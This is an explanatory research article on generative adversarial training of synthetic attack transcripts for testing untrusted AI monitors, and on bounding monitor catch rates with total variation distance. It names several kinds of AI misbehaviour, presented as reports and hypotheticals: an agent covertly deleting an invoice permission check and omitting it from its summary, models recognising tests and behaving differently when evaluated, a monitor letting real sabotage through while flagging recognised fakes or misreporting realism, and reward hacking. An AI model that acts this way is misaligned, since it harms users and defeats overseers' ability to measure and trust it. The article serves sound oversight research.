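# Training synthetic attack generators against discriminators, and whether the result can be certified as realistic

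## What is a synthetic attack, and why must it look real?

A synthetic attack is a made-up record of an AI system doing harm. Overseers (the people responsible for the system, with the tools they trust) write it, or have a model write it, to test whether a monitor would catch a real attack. Companies now use language models as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor or a command line and produce more work than anyone can read. Overseers therefore have another model do much of the reading. A model capable enough to follow the work may have learned goals in training that the overseers do not share. They have no sure way to check, so they treat it as an untrusted monitor. Real attacks are rare and unlabeled, so overseers who want to know what share of them the monitor would catch have to supply synthetic ones.

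Suppose a developer at a firm that sells billing software asks a coding agent to fix a bug that makes some due dates come out a day late. The agent reads a dozen files, runs the tests, and finds and fixes the fault in the date code. In the same edit, it deletes a check on who may download an invoice, so any customer can now download any other customer's invoices. Its closing message mentions only the dates. The full record of the session, called the transcript, contains the agent's standing instructions (its system prompt), the definitions of its tools, the developer's request, everything the agent read or ran, every edit, and the closing message. The monitor reads the transcript and scores it for suspicion.

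Models do sometimes behave like this. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code while working as autonomous agents. In a synthetic attack, though, the invoice edit comes from the overseers. They may have invented the whole session, including the test output, or planted the edit in a real session about due dates.

Now suppose the monitor can recognise that the overseers made the transcript. It can flag this one, and others that look like it, and still let real sabotage through. If it recognises 80% of the synthetic attacks and flags all of those, but catches only 10% of the attacks it classifies as real, its catch rate will be 82% in the test (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) but 10% in use.

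This can happen even if the monitor isn't trying to deceive anyone. Synthetic attacks from one source tend to share patterns, perhaps a stock phrase in the developer's request or a planted edit that always sits in the last file. An honest monitor that has learned such a pattern will score well on the test and lose that advantage in real use. The overseers can't tell from the test score alone whether the monitor is deceiving them, relying on a pattern, or doing neither.

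One remedy is to train a model, the generator, to write synthetic transcripts that a second model, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones. It is unclear whether such a loop, run with language models, can produce attacks that look real, and who could confirm that it has. The overseers need a discriminator they can trust, but the models they can trust most easily are usually small or weak. The monitor is larger and more capable, so it may notice flaws in the invoice transcript that the discriminator missed. The overseers could ask the monitor itself whether the fakes are convincing, but a monitor that wanted to keep its advantage would have good reason to say they are.

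### Evaluation awareness

Researchers have mostly encountered this problem in a related setting, where the model being tested is the one that performs the task. They call it evaluation awareness, which means a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not its output mentions this.

The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early measurement from 2025, in which Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, half from tests and half from real use, and asked nine models to tell which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. Human reviewers scored 0.996 on the agent transcripts, which suggests that the tests of the time were not well disguised. The models also mistook real use for tests too often, so part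 of their apparent skill may be a general tendency to suspect a test.

Recognising a test matters because it can change how a model behaves. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, called out its evaluators or refused to continue in about 13% of cases, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals that seemed to carry the suspicion, misbehaviour increased in some cases, though the model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors. Anthropic guessed at a benign explanation, that noticing a test may simply make the model's ethical principles more salient. Whatever the reason, the behaviour that overseers measure differs from the model's behaviour in use.

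Models sometimes behave worse in a test than in real use. In November 2026 two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in roughly matching real sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures. The models mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones, yet they respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than their suspicion that it was a test. They succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they guessed the true purpose, but in 22.8% of those in which they thought they were being tested on resisting malicious instructions hidden in the input.

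So overseers cannot correct for recognition by lowering the monitor's score, because they do not know whether recognition raised or lowered it. A monitor that mistook the invoice transcript for a test of false alarms might not flag it, and would then seem worse at catching attacks than it is.

Realism also fades as models improve. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) warns that more capable models are better at spotting synthetic data and inconsistent tool output, and that an environment that convinced one generation may look plainly artificial to the next.

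### Stated and unstated awareness

The easiest way to measure evaluation awareness is to read what the model writes. If its reasoning contains a line such as "this looks like a test", another model can find and count it. This is stated awareness, which much of the literature calls "verbalised". Awareness can also be unstated, which *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) defines as an internal state that reflects recognition of a test without causing the model to write any acknowledgement. The stated rate is therefore a lower bound on how often a model recognises tests. When it falls from one model to the next, the newer model may be recognising fewer tests, or it may only be mentioning them less often.

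There is some reason to suspect the latter. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, asked two versions of Claude Opus afterwards whether they had been in an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues report that recognition rose from 12.5% with Opus 4.5 to 45.5% with Opus 4.6, while unprompted mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think tank's overview, reports the same fall in mentions but a rise in recognition from 72% to 80%. The recognition figures may differ because the models were asked in different ways.

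AISI had seen a weaker version of this earlier. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that a preview of Opus 4.5 mentioned testing in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned first, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Yet the preview was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at identifying tests when asked. GPT-5 never mentioned testing, but this is weak evidence because AISI could not see its reasoning.

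Researchers can also check a model's internal signals for awareness that it is being tested, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the model's system card (the safety document published with a release), breaks down the results by conversation turn. In 6.5% of test turns, the internal signals pointed to awareness but the text did not. The text showed awareness in 1.1% of turns, and another 9.4% were unclear. Anyone reading only the text would have missed most of the clear cases.

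That depends on whether the internal signals can be trusted, and the evidence is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that all six open-weight models it examined separate benchmark questions from ordinary chats in their internal activations, while at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no hint of it. But benchmark questions differ from chats in many ways besides being tests, so the activations may reflect those other differences. The internal signal also barely predicted what the model wrote from prompt to prompt. The correlation never reached 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction predicted it as well.

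Donnelly and colleagues tried to settle the matter with a case where the answer is known. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its reply whenever it took a prompt for a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. Then they checked whether three families of interpretability methods could predict the sign from the model's activations. None did so reliably, even though the cues that gave the tests away were conspicuous. They had fitted the methods to the model before this training, so part of the failure may be that the methods transferred poorly to the trained model. Still, overseers lack a dependable way to detect the kind of awareness that worries them most. If the monitor's output on the invoice transcript doesn't mention a test, they learn very little about whether the transcript convinced it.

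Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, and may also understand more about how they are monitored, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

### Automated audits

Much of the evidence on realism comes from one tool, Petri. Anthropic released it in October 2025 as open-source software for automated audits, in which one model tests another. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, took over its development in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

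An audit starts from a seed, a short written instruction that describes a situation. In one example from Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), the auditor model poses as a partner in a wealth management firm who wants portfolio advice, and plants a file revealing that tomorrow's update will make the adviser push risky investments on every client. The auditor uses the seed to write the target's system prompt, invent its tools and play the user. When the target calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result. If the target refuses or shows suspicion, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another approach. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, has more than 170 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions, including evaluation awareness.

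In a standard audit, everything the target sees is invented, so the auditor's job is much like that of a generator of synthetic attacks. Auditors have often done it badly. Anthropic acknowledged that early versions produced tools with vague names like "analyze_documents" and no hint of how they might work. Souly and colleagues criticized suspiciously convenient tools, obviously fake tool output and users who did not act like users.

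They also distinguished environment tells, which are clues in the simulated surroundings, from task tells, which are clues in what somebody asks or does. The distinction applies directly to the invoice example. If the test suite takes exactly 2.00 seconds on every run, or a file has 310 lines on one reading and 290 on the next with no edit in between, that is an environment tell. A comment beside the permission check saying that nobody reviews this file would be a task tell. *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* (2025) lists the features that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cited when it judged scenarios from a well-known test of scheming: a contradiction between the system prompt and later instructions in 97% of cases, explicit threats to the AI in 89%, and references to monitoring and suspicious technical details in 83%.

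More care can remove environment tells. Task tells are harder to remove, because in a synthetic attack the harm itself may be one. If nearly every deleted permission check a monitor has seen was part of a test, the deletion suggests a test, and overseers cannot remove it without removing the attack. Souly and colleagues argue that if the same tasks appear in tests and in real use, they will raise the same suspicion in both, so the test remains a fair sample. For example, a monitor that treats every deleted check as a test will treat a real one the same way. The argument fails if real attacks look different from the ones overseers think to write.

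Work on audits has also relied heavily on stated awareness. For *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic revised seeds and filtered the auditor's output until targets mentioned testing less often. The developers expected unstated awareness to fall too, but had no concrete evidence of how much. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) considered the worst case, a scheming model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. They therefore preferred to have a judge compare each audit with real transcripts, and to count how often the judge mistook the audit for the real one.

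### How far the evidence reaches

Most published experiments involve audits like these or simulated users, and very few show attacks to a monitor. The target of an audit sees the scene one turn at a time while working in it. A monitor gets the finished transcript and can compare a file listing near the start with another near the end, which probably makes environment tells easier to find. Also, an audit only has to give the target an opportunity to do harm, whereas a synthetic attack has to contain the harm. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage in any of their sessions, so their results on realism describe transcripts in which an agent could have done something like the invoice edit but did not.

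The closest published match to the monitor's position is a side-by-side comparison, in which a model reads two finished transcripts and picks the one that came from a test. When Souly and colleagues ran ordinary coding tasks through their improved version of Petri, the best model picked correctly 62% of the time, not far above chance. When they ran the sabotage scenarios, every model they tried judged the simulated transcripts to be more test-like than the real ones.

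## How does training a generator against a discriminator work?

A discriminator that can identify synthetic transcripts can also help improve them, because the generator could change whatever distinguished them from real ones. In generative adversarial training, the discriminator trains on the generator's latest transcripts alongside real ones, then the generator trains on the discriminator's scores, and the two keep alternating. Two models trained this way form a generative adversarial network, or GAN. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method, tested it on small images, and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

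### The objective

Let p(x) be the probability that real use produces a transcript x, and q(x) the probability that the generator writes it. The discriminator reads x and returns D(x), a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that x is real when half the transcripts it sees are real. Both models train on one quantity, the value function:

V(D, G) = Σ p(x) log D(x) + Σ q(x) log(1 − D(x))

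The sums run over all possible transcripts, and the logarithms are natural. Training adjusts the discriminator D to make V large by scoring real transcripts near 1 and synthetic ones near 0. It adjusts the generator G to make V small, which G can do only by changing q.

To find the best discriminator for a given generator, look at a single transcript. It contributes p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V, and a discriminator with no limits can choose D(x) for every transcript separately. The slope of that contribution is p(x)/D(x) − q(x)/(1 − D(x)). It is positive when D(x) is small, negative when D(x) is large, and zero at

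D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

Now put D* back into V. Write m(x) for the average of p(x) and q(x). Then D*(x) is half of p(x)/m(x), and 1 − D*(x) is half of q(x)/m(x). The two halves contribute −log 2 each, which leaves

V(D*, G) = −log 4 + Σ p(x) log(p(x)/m(x)) + Σ q(x) log(q(x)/m(x)).

Each remaining sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. The average of these two sums is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q, so

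V(D*, G) = −log 4 + 2 JSD(p, q).

A generator that lowers V against the best discriminator therefore brings its distribution closer to the real one. V cannot fall below −log 4, about −1.386, and it reaches that value only when q equals p. D* is then ½ for every transcript, so the discriminator does no better than chance.

Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches this point if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and the generator adjusts q directly, in small steps. Real training instead adjusts the parameters of a neural network, which changes q only indirectly. It also updates the discriminator a little at a time, because training it to completion in every round would take too much computation and would overfit a finite set of examples.

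### A worked example

Suppose typos appear in 30% of real transcripts and 10% of synthetic ones, and the two kinds are otherwise identical. D* is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75 for a transcript with a typo and 0.7/(0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 0.44 for one without. If the discriminator labels a transcript real whenever D* is above 0.5, it correctly classifies 30% of the real transcripts and 90% of the synthetic ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 60%. No other rule does better, because typos are the only difference. V is −1.321, slightly above its minimum, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.03, out of a maximum of 0.69.

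The generator benefits from adding typos, because a transcript with a typo scores 0.75 and one without scores 0.44. Once its typo rate reaches 30%, both scores are 0.5 and the discriminator can no longer use typos to identify generated transcripts. The discriminator must then find another clue, perhaps that the test suite takes exactly 2.00 seconds on every run, and the generator must learn to remove that one too. Overseers could have corrected the typo rate by hand, but the loop is useful because nobody has to identify the clue in advance.

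### What changes for text

With images, the discriminator can give the generator detailed corrections. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would raise the discriminator's score, and training carries this information (the gradient) back through the discriminator to the generator's parameters. This does not work directly for text, because a language model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) from a fixed vocabulary. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *SeqGAN* that a slight change to a token, such as moving one hundredth of the way from "invoice" to "receipt", makes little sense because the vocabulary probably has no token that corresponds to the result.

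Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns from rewards. Each action is the choice of the next token, and the reward is the discriminator's score for the finished text. If the score is high, the generator is updated to make the tokens it chose more probable. This policy-gradient method needs the gradient of the generator's own probabilities, but it needs only the score from the discriminator.

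A single score for a long transcript gives little indication of which tokens raised it. Yu and colleagues estimated each token's contribution by stopping there, letting the generator finish the text several times, and averaging the scores. That would be slow for a coding session with dozens of tool calls. Many recent systems use GRPO, which compares whole outputs. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) used it in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* to train small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat's answers. The generator writes eight answers to the same prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. In the typo example, if one of the eight transcripts contains a typo, its adjusted score is about +2.6 and the other seven get about −0.4. The update then makes the transcript with the typo more probable and the others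 slightly less probable.

The other substitute for gradients is to train on pairs. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) is a way to train a model on choices between two texts without reinforcement learning, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced for human preferences. A discriminator can make the choices instead. The derivation starts from a familiar goal, to earn a high reward r while paying a penalty of strength β for drifting from a reference model. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the best model for this goal gives each text a probability proportional to q₀(x) exp(r(x)/β), where q₀ is the reference model. Turn that round, and the reward is

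r(x) = β log(q(x)/q₀(x)) + a constant,

and the constant is the same for every answer to one prompt. It cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another. The model's own probabilities therefore imply how much better one text is than the other, and training can work on them directly by minimising

−log σ( β log[q(chosen)/q₀(chosen)] − β log[q(rejected)/q₀(rejected)] ),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the generator moves probability from the rejected text to the chosen one.

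Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, used DPO to train simulated users of a mental health chatbot. After each user message, their discriminator estimates the probability P that the session is real. The message's reward is the resulting change in the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)). If P starts at 0.5, a message with a typo that raises it to 0.75 would earn 1.10, and one without a typo that lowers it to 0.44 would earn −0.24. For the two messages with the lowest rewards, they sampled eight alternatives and paired them by the discriminator's ranking. They kept a pair only if the chosen message had a positive reward and the rejected one had a negative reward. After the DPO update, they trained a new discriminator on the latest generator's output alone.

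Zhu and colleagues argue that working in separate rounds naturally prevents reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at what the score should measure. That claim seems too strong. Within a round, the generator cannot test new exploits against the discriminator, because the pairs are already fixed. But the pairs contain the discriminator's mistakes, and the generator will learn those too.

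### The loop for the invoice attack

A generator trained only to produce realistic transcripts can leave the attack out. A transcript in which the agent only fixes the due dates is realistic but useless as a test. The overseers therefore need a second reward for transcripts that contain a working attack. For the invoice edit, they can run the edited code, log in as one customer, and request another customer's invoice. The transcript passes if the download succeeds.

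*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri et al., 2026) addresses a similar problem with bug fixes, which have to pass tests and also look like a programmer's work. It multiplies the two rewards, so an output earns its realism score, D(x), if it passes and 0 if it fails. If the rewards were added, the generator could do fairly well by meeting only one of the requirements. For example, a harmless transcript that scores 0.9 for realism would earn 0.9, and a working attack so clumsy that it scores 0.05 would earn 1.05. When the rewards are multiplied, they earn 0 and 0.05. In the paper's experiments, choosing multiplication over addition made little difference for bug fixing but a large difference in an arithmetic task where the generator could cheat by rewriting the tests.

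Damani and colleagues use D(x) as the realism reward, rather than log D(x). Since log D(x) is always negative, using it would give a working attack a lower reward than a failed one, which earns 0. With D(x), the generator minimises the Vincze–Le Cam divergence instead of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but both are zero only when the distributions match.

For the invoice attack, the whole loop looks like this:

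1. Collect reference transcripts, the real sessions with which the discriminator will compare the synthetic ones. Set some aside.
2. Warm up both models. Fine-tune the generator on reference transcripts, then train the discriminator to tell its first attempts from real sessions.
3. Give the generator a brief, such as "billing software, late due dates, remove the check on invoice downloads", and have it write eight transcripts. Do the same for many other briefs.
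4. Run the attack check on every transcript.
5. Train the discriminator on equal numbers of reference transcripts and synthetic ones that passed. It can ignore the failures, which earn nothing whatever their score.
6. Score each transcript with the updated discriminator. The reward is D(x) if the attack works and 0 otherwise.
7. Update the generator. With policy gradients, raise the probability of transcripts that beat the average for their brief. With DPO, pair a high-reward transcript with a low-reward one from the same brief and train on the pair. Either way, penalise drift from an earlier version of the generator.
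8. Return to step 3, until the discriminator's accuracy on new transcripts stops falling.

These steps assume that the reference transcripts include attacks. If all the transcripts are harmless, the missing permission check is a task tell that the generator cannot remove without failing step 4.

The attack check can also make the output less varied, because the generator may learn one deletion that always passes and put it in every session. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* describes this kind of collapse in a model that plays chords to a live melody. Training on a reward for musical coherence tended to make the output less diverse. The paper proposes adding a discriminator that trains alongside the model, since output that is more repetitive than real music is easy to distinguish from it.

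### How training fails

Suppose the overseers train the discriminator once, freeze it, and then train the generator. In the typo example, the frozen discriminator still gives 0.75 to any transcript with a typo and 0.44 to any without, so the generator scores highest by putting a typo in every transcript. Its average score rises from 0.47 to 0.75, well above the 0.53 that real transcripts get. But the fakes are now much easier to tell from real transcripts, and a discriminator trained on the new output would be right 85% of the time, up from 60%.

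Barnett (2018), in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, proved the general result that the best generator against a fixed discriminator produces only the single output with the highest score. Chi and colleagues saw the beginnings of this in a language model. When they froze the discriminator, the generator began to exploit it after about 300 training steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far from the style it should have imitated. When the discriminator kept training, they saw no sign of exploitation over thousands of steps.

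The same tendency appears, more weakly, whenever the generator changes faster than the discriminator can follow. The generator then tends to concentrate on a few outputs that currently score well, which is called mode collapse. Goodfellow and colleagues called it "the Helvetica scenario" and warned against training the generator too long between updates of the discriminator. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) distinguishes the loss of whole categories from a loss of variety within the data. Among synthetic attacks, the first might mean that every attack deletes a permission check and none leaks a password, and the second that all the developers write in the same tone. Collapse is not inevitable. In that paper's test on images of digits, reasonably sized models covered all 1,000 categories without special measures. But collapse would be especially harmful here, because the monitor's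 catch rate would be measured on only one kind of attack and the monitor could learn to recognise the repetition.

Collapse often leads to oscillation. Once every synthetic transcript has a typo, an updated discriminator treats typos as a sign of a fake. The generator then stops producing typos, which makes them a sign of a real transcript again, and the cycle repeats.

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) reduces this to a case where the generator and discriminator have one parameter each. All the real data sit at zero, the generator puts all its output at a single number θ, and the discriminator learns only a slope, which determines whether larger numbers look more or less real. If θ is positive, the discriminator learns that larger numbers look fake, and θ moves down. The slope is still there when θ reaches zero, so θ overshoots into negative numbers and the slope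 has to reverse. Without an added penalty to damp this motion, training never converges. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) proves the same for a newer objective, under which training in this toy case "runs in circles".

Training language models this way can also be unstable. Damani and colleagues found that a discriminator that read whole stories relied heavily on their length, and the length of the generator's stories swung widely during training. Training became steadier when the discriminator instead saw short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. That works when overseers know which features matter, but a monitor reads the full transcript and could use whatever the descriptions leave out. In an appendix, *tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* reports that another attempt, a loop for writing realistic user prompts, was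 unstable and never converged.

Training can also stall because the discriminator is too good. If it scores every synthetic transcript near 0, the generator gets little signal about which attempts are slightly better. In the original objective, the term log(1 − D(x)) is nearly flat when D(x) is near 0, so Goodfellow and colleagues suggested training the generator to maximise log D(x) instead. This leads to the same solution but gives a much stronger signal early on. GRPO doesn't have quite the same problem because it rescales the scores within each group, but if all eight transcripts score about 0.001, the rescaling mostly magnifies noise.

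A more powerful discriminator therefore does not always produce a better generator. Chi and colleagues got slightly worse results when they trained a 3-billion-parameter generator against a 7-billion-parameter discriminator than when the two were the same size. Skipping the warm-up for either model also worsened the results. When the generator had no warm-up, the discriminator could separate the two kinds of text too easily at the start.

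### What a discriminator at chance means

Chance accuracy in the discriminator does not prove that the generator's outputs are realistic, though overseers might take it as proof. In theory, training ends with a discriminator that can only guess, but that theorem is about the best possible discriminator. The discriminator used in training is a particular network with limited capacity and a limited number of examples, and the generator has been trained throughout to produce outputs that this network scores highly.

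Fuge (2025), in *GAN Training Pitfalls*, uses a toy dataset of points arranged in a ring to show that the discriminator's loss can suggest success even when the generator's output lacks diversity. The loss is V with its sign reversed, so guessing gives 1.386. In one run, the generator learned ten times as fast as the discriminator. The loss ended at 1.370, close to chance, but the generator's points were bunched together, with a diversity of 0.34 on Fuge's measure. Another run used a technique that keeps the discriminator's output from changing too abruptly. The loss ended at 1.382, also close to chance, but the diversity was 4.61.

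A discriminator may also be at chance because it doesn't check the features that differ. Suppose the generator has matched the real typo rate exactly, but 20% of its transcripts give two different lengths for a file that nobody edited, and no real transcript does. A discriminator that checks only spelling is right 50% of the time. One that also compared the file lengths would be right 60% of the time, the same accuracy the original discriminator had before the generator fixed its typos. Training won't push the generator to correct the lengths, because they don't affect its reward. An untrusted monitor that checks them can still use them to identify synthetic attacks.

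In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved that a generator's output can be far from the real distribution even when a discriminator of limited size does no better than chance at telling them apart. They also point out that the game between generator and discriminator may have no stable end point.

Overseers also cannot compare the discriminator's scores across rounds to see whether realism is improving. A score of 0.5 in the third round and the same score in the thirtieth come from different discriminators, each trained against a different set of fakes. *GLARE* (2026), which trains a language model in a loop of this kind to forecast social dynamics, warns against reading the score as a calibrated measure of quality independent of the current generator.

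A better check is for the overseers to train a new discriminator from scratch on the finished generator's output and test it on held-out transcripts. The generator has had no chance to adapt to this discriminator, so if the new discriminator also can't tell the fakes from real transcripts, the generator probably isn't just exploiting the quirks of one network. But if the new discriminator is also too small to keep track of file lengths, it will miss the same mismatch as the old one.

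## How is indistinguishability measured, and what does a score promise?

Overseers who test a monitor on synthetic attacks can put an upper limit on how far its catch rate could fall on real ones if they know how accurately the monitor could tell the two apart. This calculation requires the reference transcripts to be real attacks, and overseers rarely have many of those.

### Scores for one transcript and for two

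An observer's single-transcript accuracy is the share of transcripts it labels correctly when half are real and half are synthetic. Guessing gives 50%. The even split matters because if 95% of the transcripts were real, an observer that labeled every transcript real would be right 95% of the time.

Most discriminators return a realism score, and the overseers choose a threshold below which a transcript counts as synthetic. A higher threshold catches more fakes but also mislabels more real transcripts. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of fakes caught against the share of real transcripts mislabelled at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the discriminator's performance in one number that doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

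The AUC is also the discriminator's pairwise accuracy, which is the probability that it scores a randomly drawn real transcript higher than a randomly drawn synthetic one, with a tie counting as half. In medical imaging, this equality led to a widely used method called two-alternative forced choice, according to *ROC and the bounds on tail probabilities* (2009).

The realism win rate is the share of pairs of real and synthetic transcripts in which a judge, usually a language model, picks the synthetic one as more realistic, so a win rate of 45% means a pairwise accuracy of 55%. A language model may compare two transcripts differently when it reads both at once than when it scores each alone.

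### Total variation distance

Single-transcript and pairwise accuracy both run from 50% to 100%, but they aren't interchangeable. What connects them is the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. An event here is any property a transcript can have, such as containing a typo. With p for the real distribution and q for the synthetic one,

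TV = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|.

In the earlier example, typos appeared in 30% of real transcripts and 10% of synthetic ones, and nothing else differed. The TV is 0.20.

Suppose an observer labels as synthetic every transcript in some set S. It is right about a share q(S) of the synthetic transcripts and 1 − p(S) of the real ones, so its accuracy is ½ + ½(q(S) − p(S)). The best choice of S makes the difference in brackets equal to TV, which gives

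best single-transcript accuracy = ½ + TV/2.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives the same result as a minimum error rate of (1 − TV)/2. For the typos, the minimum error is 40%, which matches the earlier maximum accuracy of 60%.

For pairs, the best observer computes the likelihood ratio p(x)/q(x) for each transcript and picks the one with the higher ratio as real. No other statistic gives a higher ROC curve at any point, a result known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) sets out. The area under that curve depends on more than the TV, so the TV fixes only a range:

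½ + TV/2 ≤ best pairwise accuracy ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

The upper limit holds because, at any threshold, the share of fakes caught is at most TV higher than the share of real transcripts mislabelled as fake. The curve therefore lies on or below a line that starts at height TV, rises with slope 1 and flattens out at 1. The area under that line is ½ + TV − TV²/2. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) discuss this limit in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* because others had used it to argue that detecting machine-written text is close to impossible. The lower limit holds because the best curve touches the sloped part of the line somewhere and never bends upward. The area under the curve is therefore at least the area under two straight segments, one from the lower left corner to that point and one from there to the upper right corner, which is ½ + TV/2.

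Two cases with a TV of 0.20 show both ends of the range. With the typos, the best observer picks correctly in 60% of pairs, the same as for single transcripts. For the second case, suppose that 20% of synthetic transcripts give two lengths for a file nobody edited, which never happens in real ones, and that in 20% of real transcripts the developer cancels a command halfway, which never happens in synthetic ones. The best observer is still right about 60% of single transcripts. But 36% of pairs contain at least one of these giveaways, and the observer gets all of those right and half of the other 64% by guessing, for a pairwise accuracy of 68%.

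| TV | Best accuracy on one transcript | Best accuracy on pairs | Lowest real catch rate if the synthetic one is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 51% | 51–52% | 88% |
| 0.10 | 55% | 55–59.5% | 80% |
| 0.20 | 60% | 60–68% | 70% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 75–87.5% | 40% |
| 0.80 | 90% | 90–98% | 10% |

Overseers can also use the realism win rate to bound the total variation distance (TV). If the best possible judge has a realism win rate of w, the TV lies between 1 − √(2w) and 1 − 2w. A win rate of 40% would put it between 0.11 and 0.20.

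### From distance to catch rate

The last column of the table follows directly from the definition. "The monitor flags this transcript" is itself an event, so its probability on real attacks and its probability on synthetic ones can differ by at most TV:

catch rate on real attacks ≥ catch rate on synthetic attacks − TV.

If the best possible discriminator is 55% accurate, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.10, and a monitor that catches 90% of synthetic attacks must catch at least 80% of real ones. This holds whether or not the monitor is honest, whichever clues it uses, and even if it sometimes flags at random. A certificate of realism is a justified claim that a stated class of observers can separate synthetic from real attacks by no more than a stated margin. It would be valuable because overseers would not need to know anything about the monitor's motives.

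The limit also explains how the monitor's catch rate could fall from 82% in the test to 10% in use. The monitor identified 80% of the synthetic attacks as synthetic and never mistook a real attack for a synthetic one, so TV was at least 0.80. The limit on the fall was therefore at least 80 points, which is more than the 72 points observed.

Running more synthetic attacks cannot make up for their lack of realism. Suppose half of all real attacks have a feature that no synthetic attack has, and the monitor flags every attack without it. The monitor may flag all of the attacks with that feature or none of them. The true catch rate is either 100% or 50%, but the test results are the same in both cases. Overseers who guess 75% will be wrong by 25 points however many synthetic attacks they run. Srivastava proves a general form of this result for models whose behaviour depends on a hidden condition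 that is rare in tests and common in use.

A certificate helps least when overseers need a very low miss rate, because it only limits how many percentage points higher the miss rate could be on real attacks than on synthetic ones. With a TV of 0.10, a monitor that misses 1% of synthetic attacks could miss 11% of real ones. To guarantee that the same monitor misses no more than 2% of real attacks, overseers would need to know that the best possible discriminator's accuracy was 50.5% or lower.

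### Whose accuracy counts

The limit holds for the best accuracy available to the monitor. The accuracy of a discriminator that the overseers trained gives only a lower bound on the TV. If a small discriminator is right 55% of the time, TV is at least 0.10, but it could be 0.50 if the monitor compares file lengths and the small discriminator doesn't. Overseers can therefore prove that synthetic attacks are unrealistic by finding one observer that recognises them, but an observer's failure to recognise them doesn't prove that they are realistic.

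However, the overseers only need to rule out differences that the monitor could detect. Two distributions may differ in a pattern that would take centuries of computation to find, and the monitor couldn't use that pattern either. Its catch rate can change by at most the largest difference in the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event it could detect. That difference may be much smaller than the full TV distance, and a certificate would only need to bound the smaller one.

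*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) handles a similar problem by fixing the level of detail in advance. It sorts the tasks an agent meets in evaluation and in deployment into a finite set of categories, then estimates the total variation (TV) distance at that level of detail as half the sum of the absolute differences in category frequency. The estimate is easy to compute, and the paper proves a bound on its sampling error. The estimate can support claims about behaviour only if differences at that level of detail control the expected performance of a whole class of agents, and the paper states when they do.

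For the generator that matched the real typo rate but got file lengths wrong in 20% of its transcripts, the estimated total variation distance (TV) depends on the categories used. It is 0 with two categories, typo and no typo, and 0.20 when each is split by whether the file lengths agree. Overseers could rely on the estimate of 0 only for a monitor whose decisions ignored file lengths.

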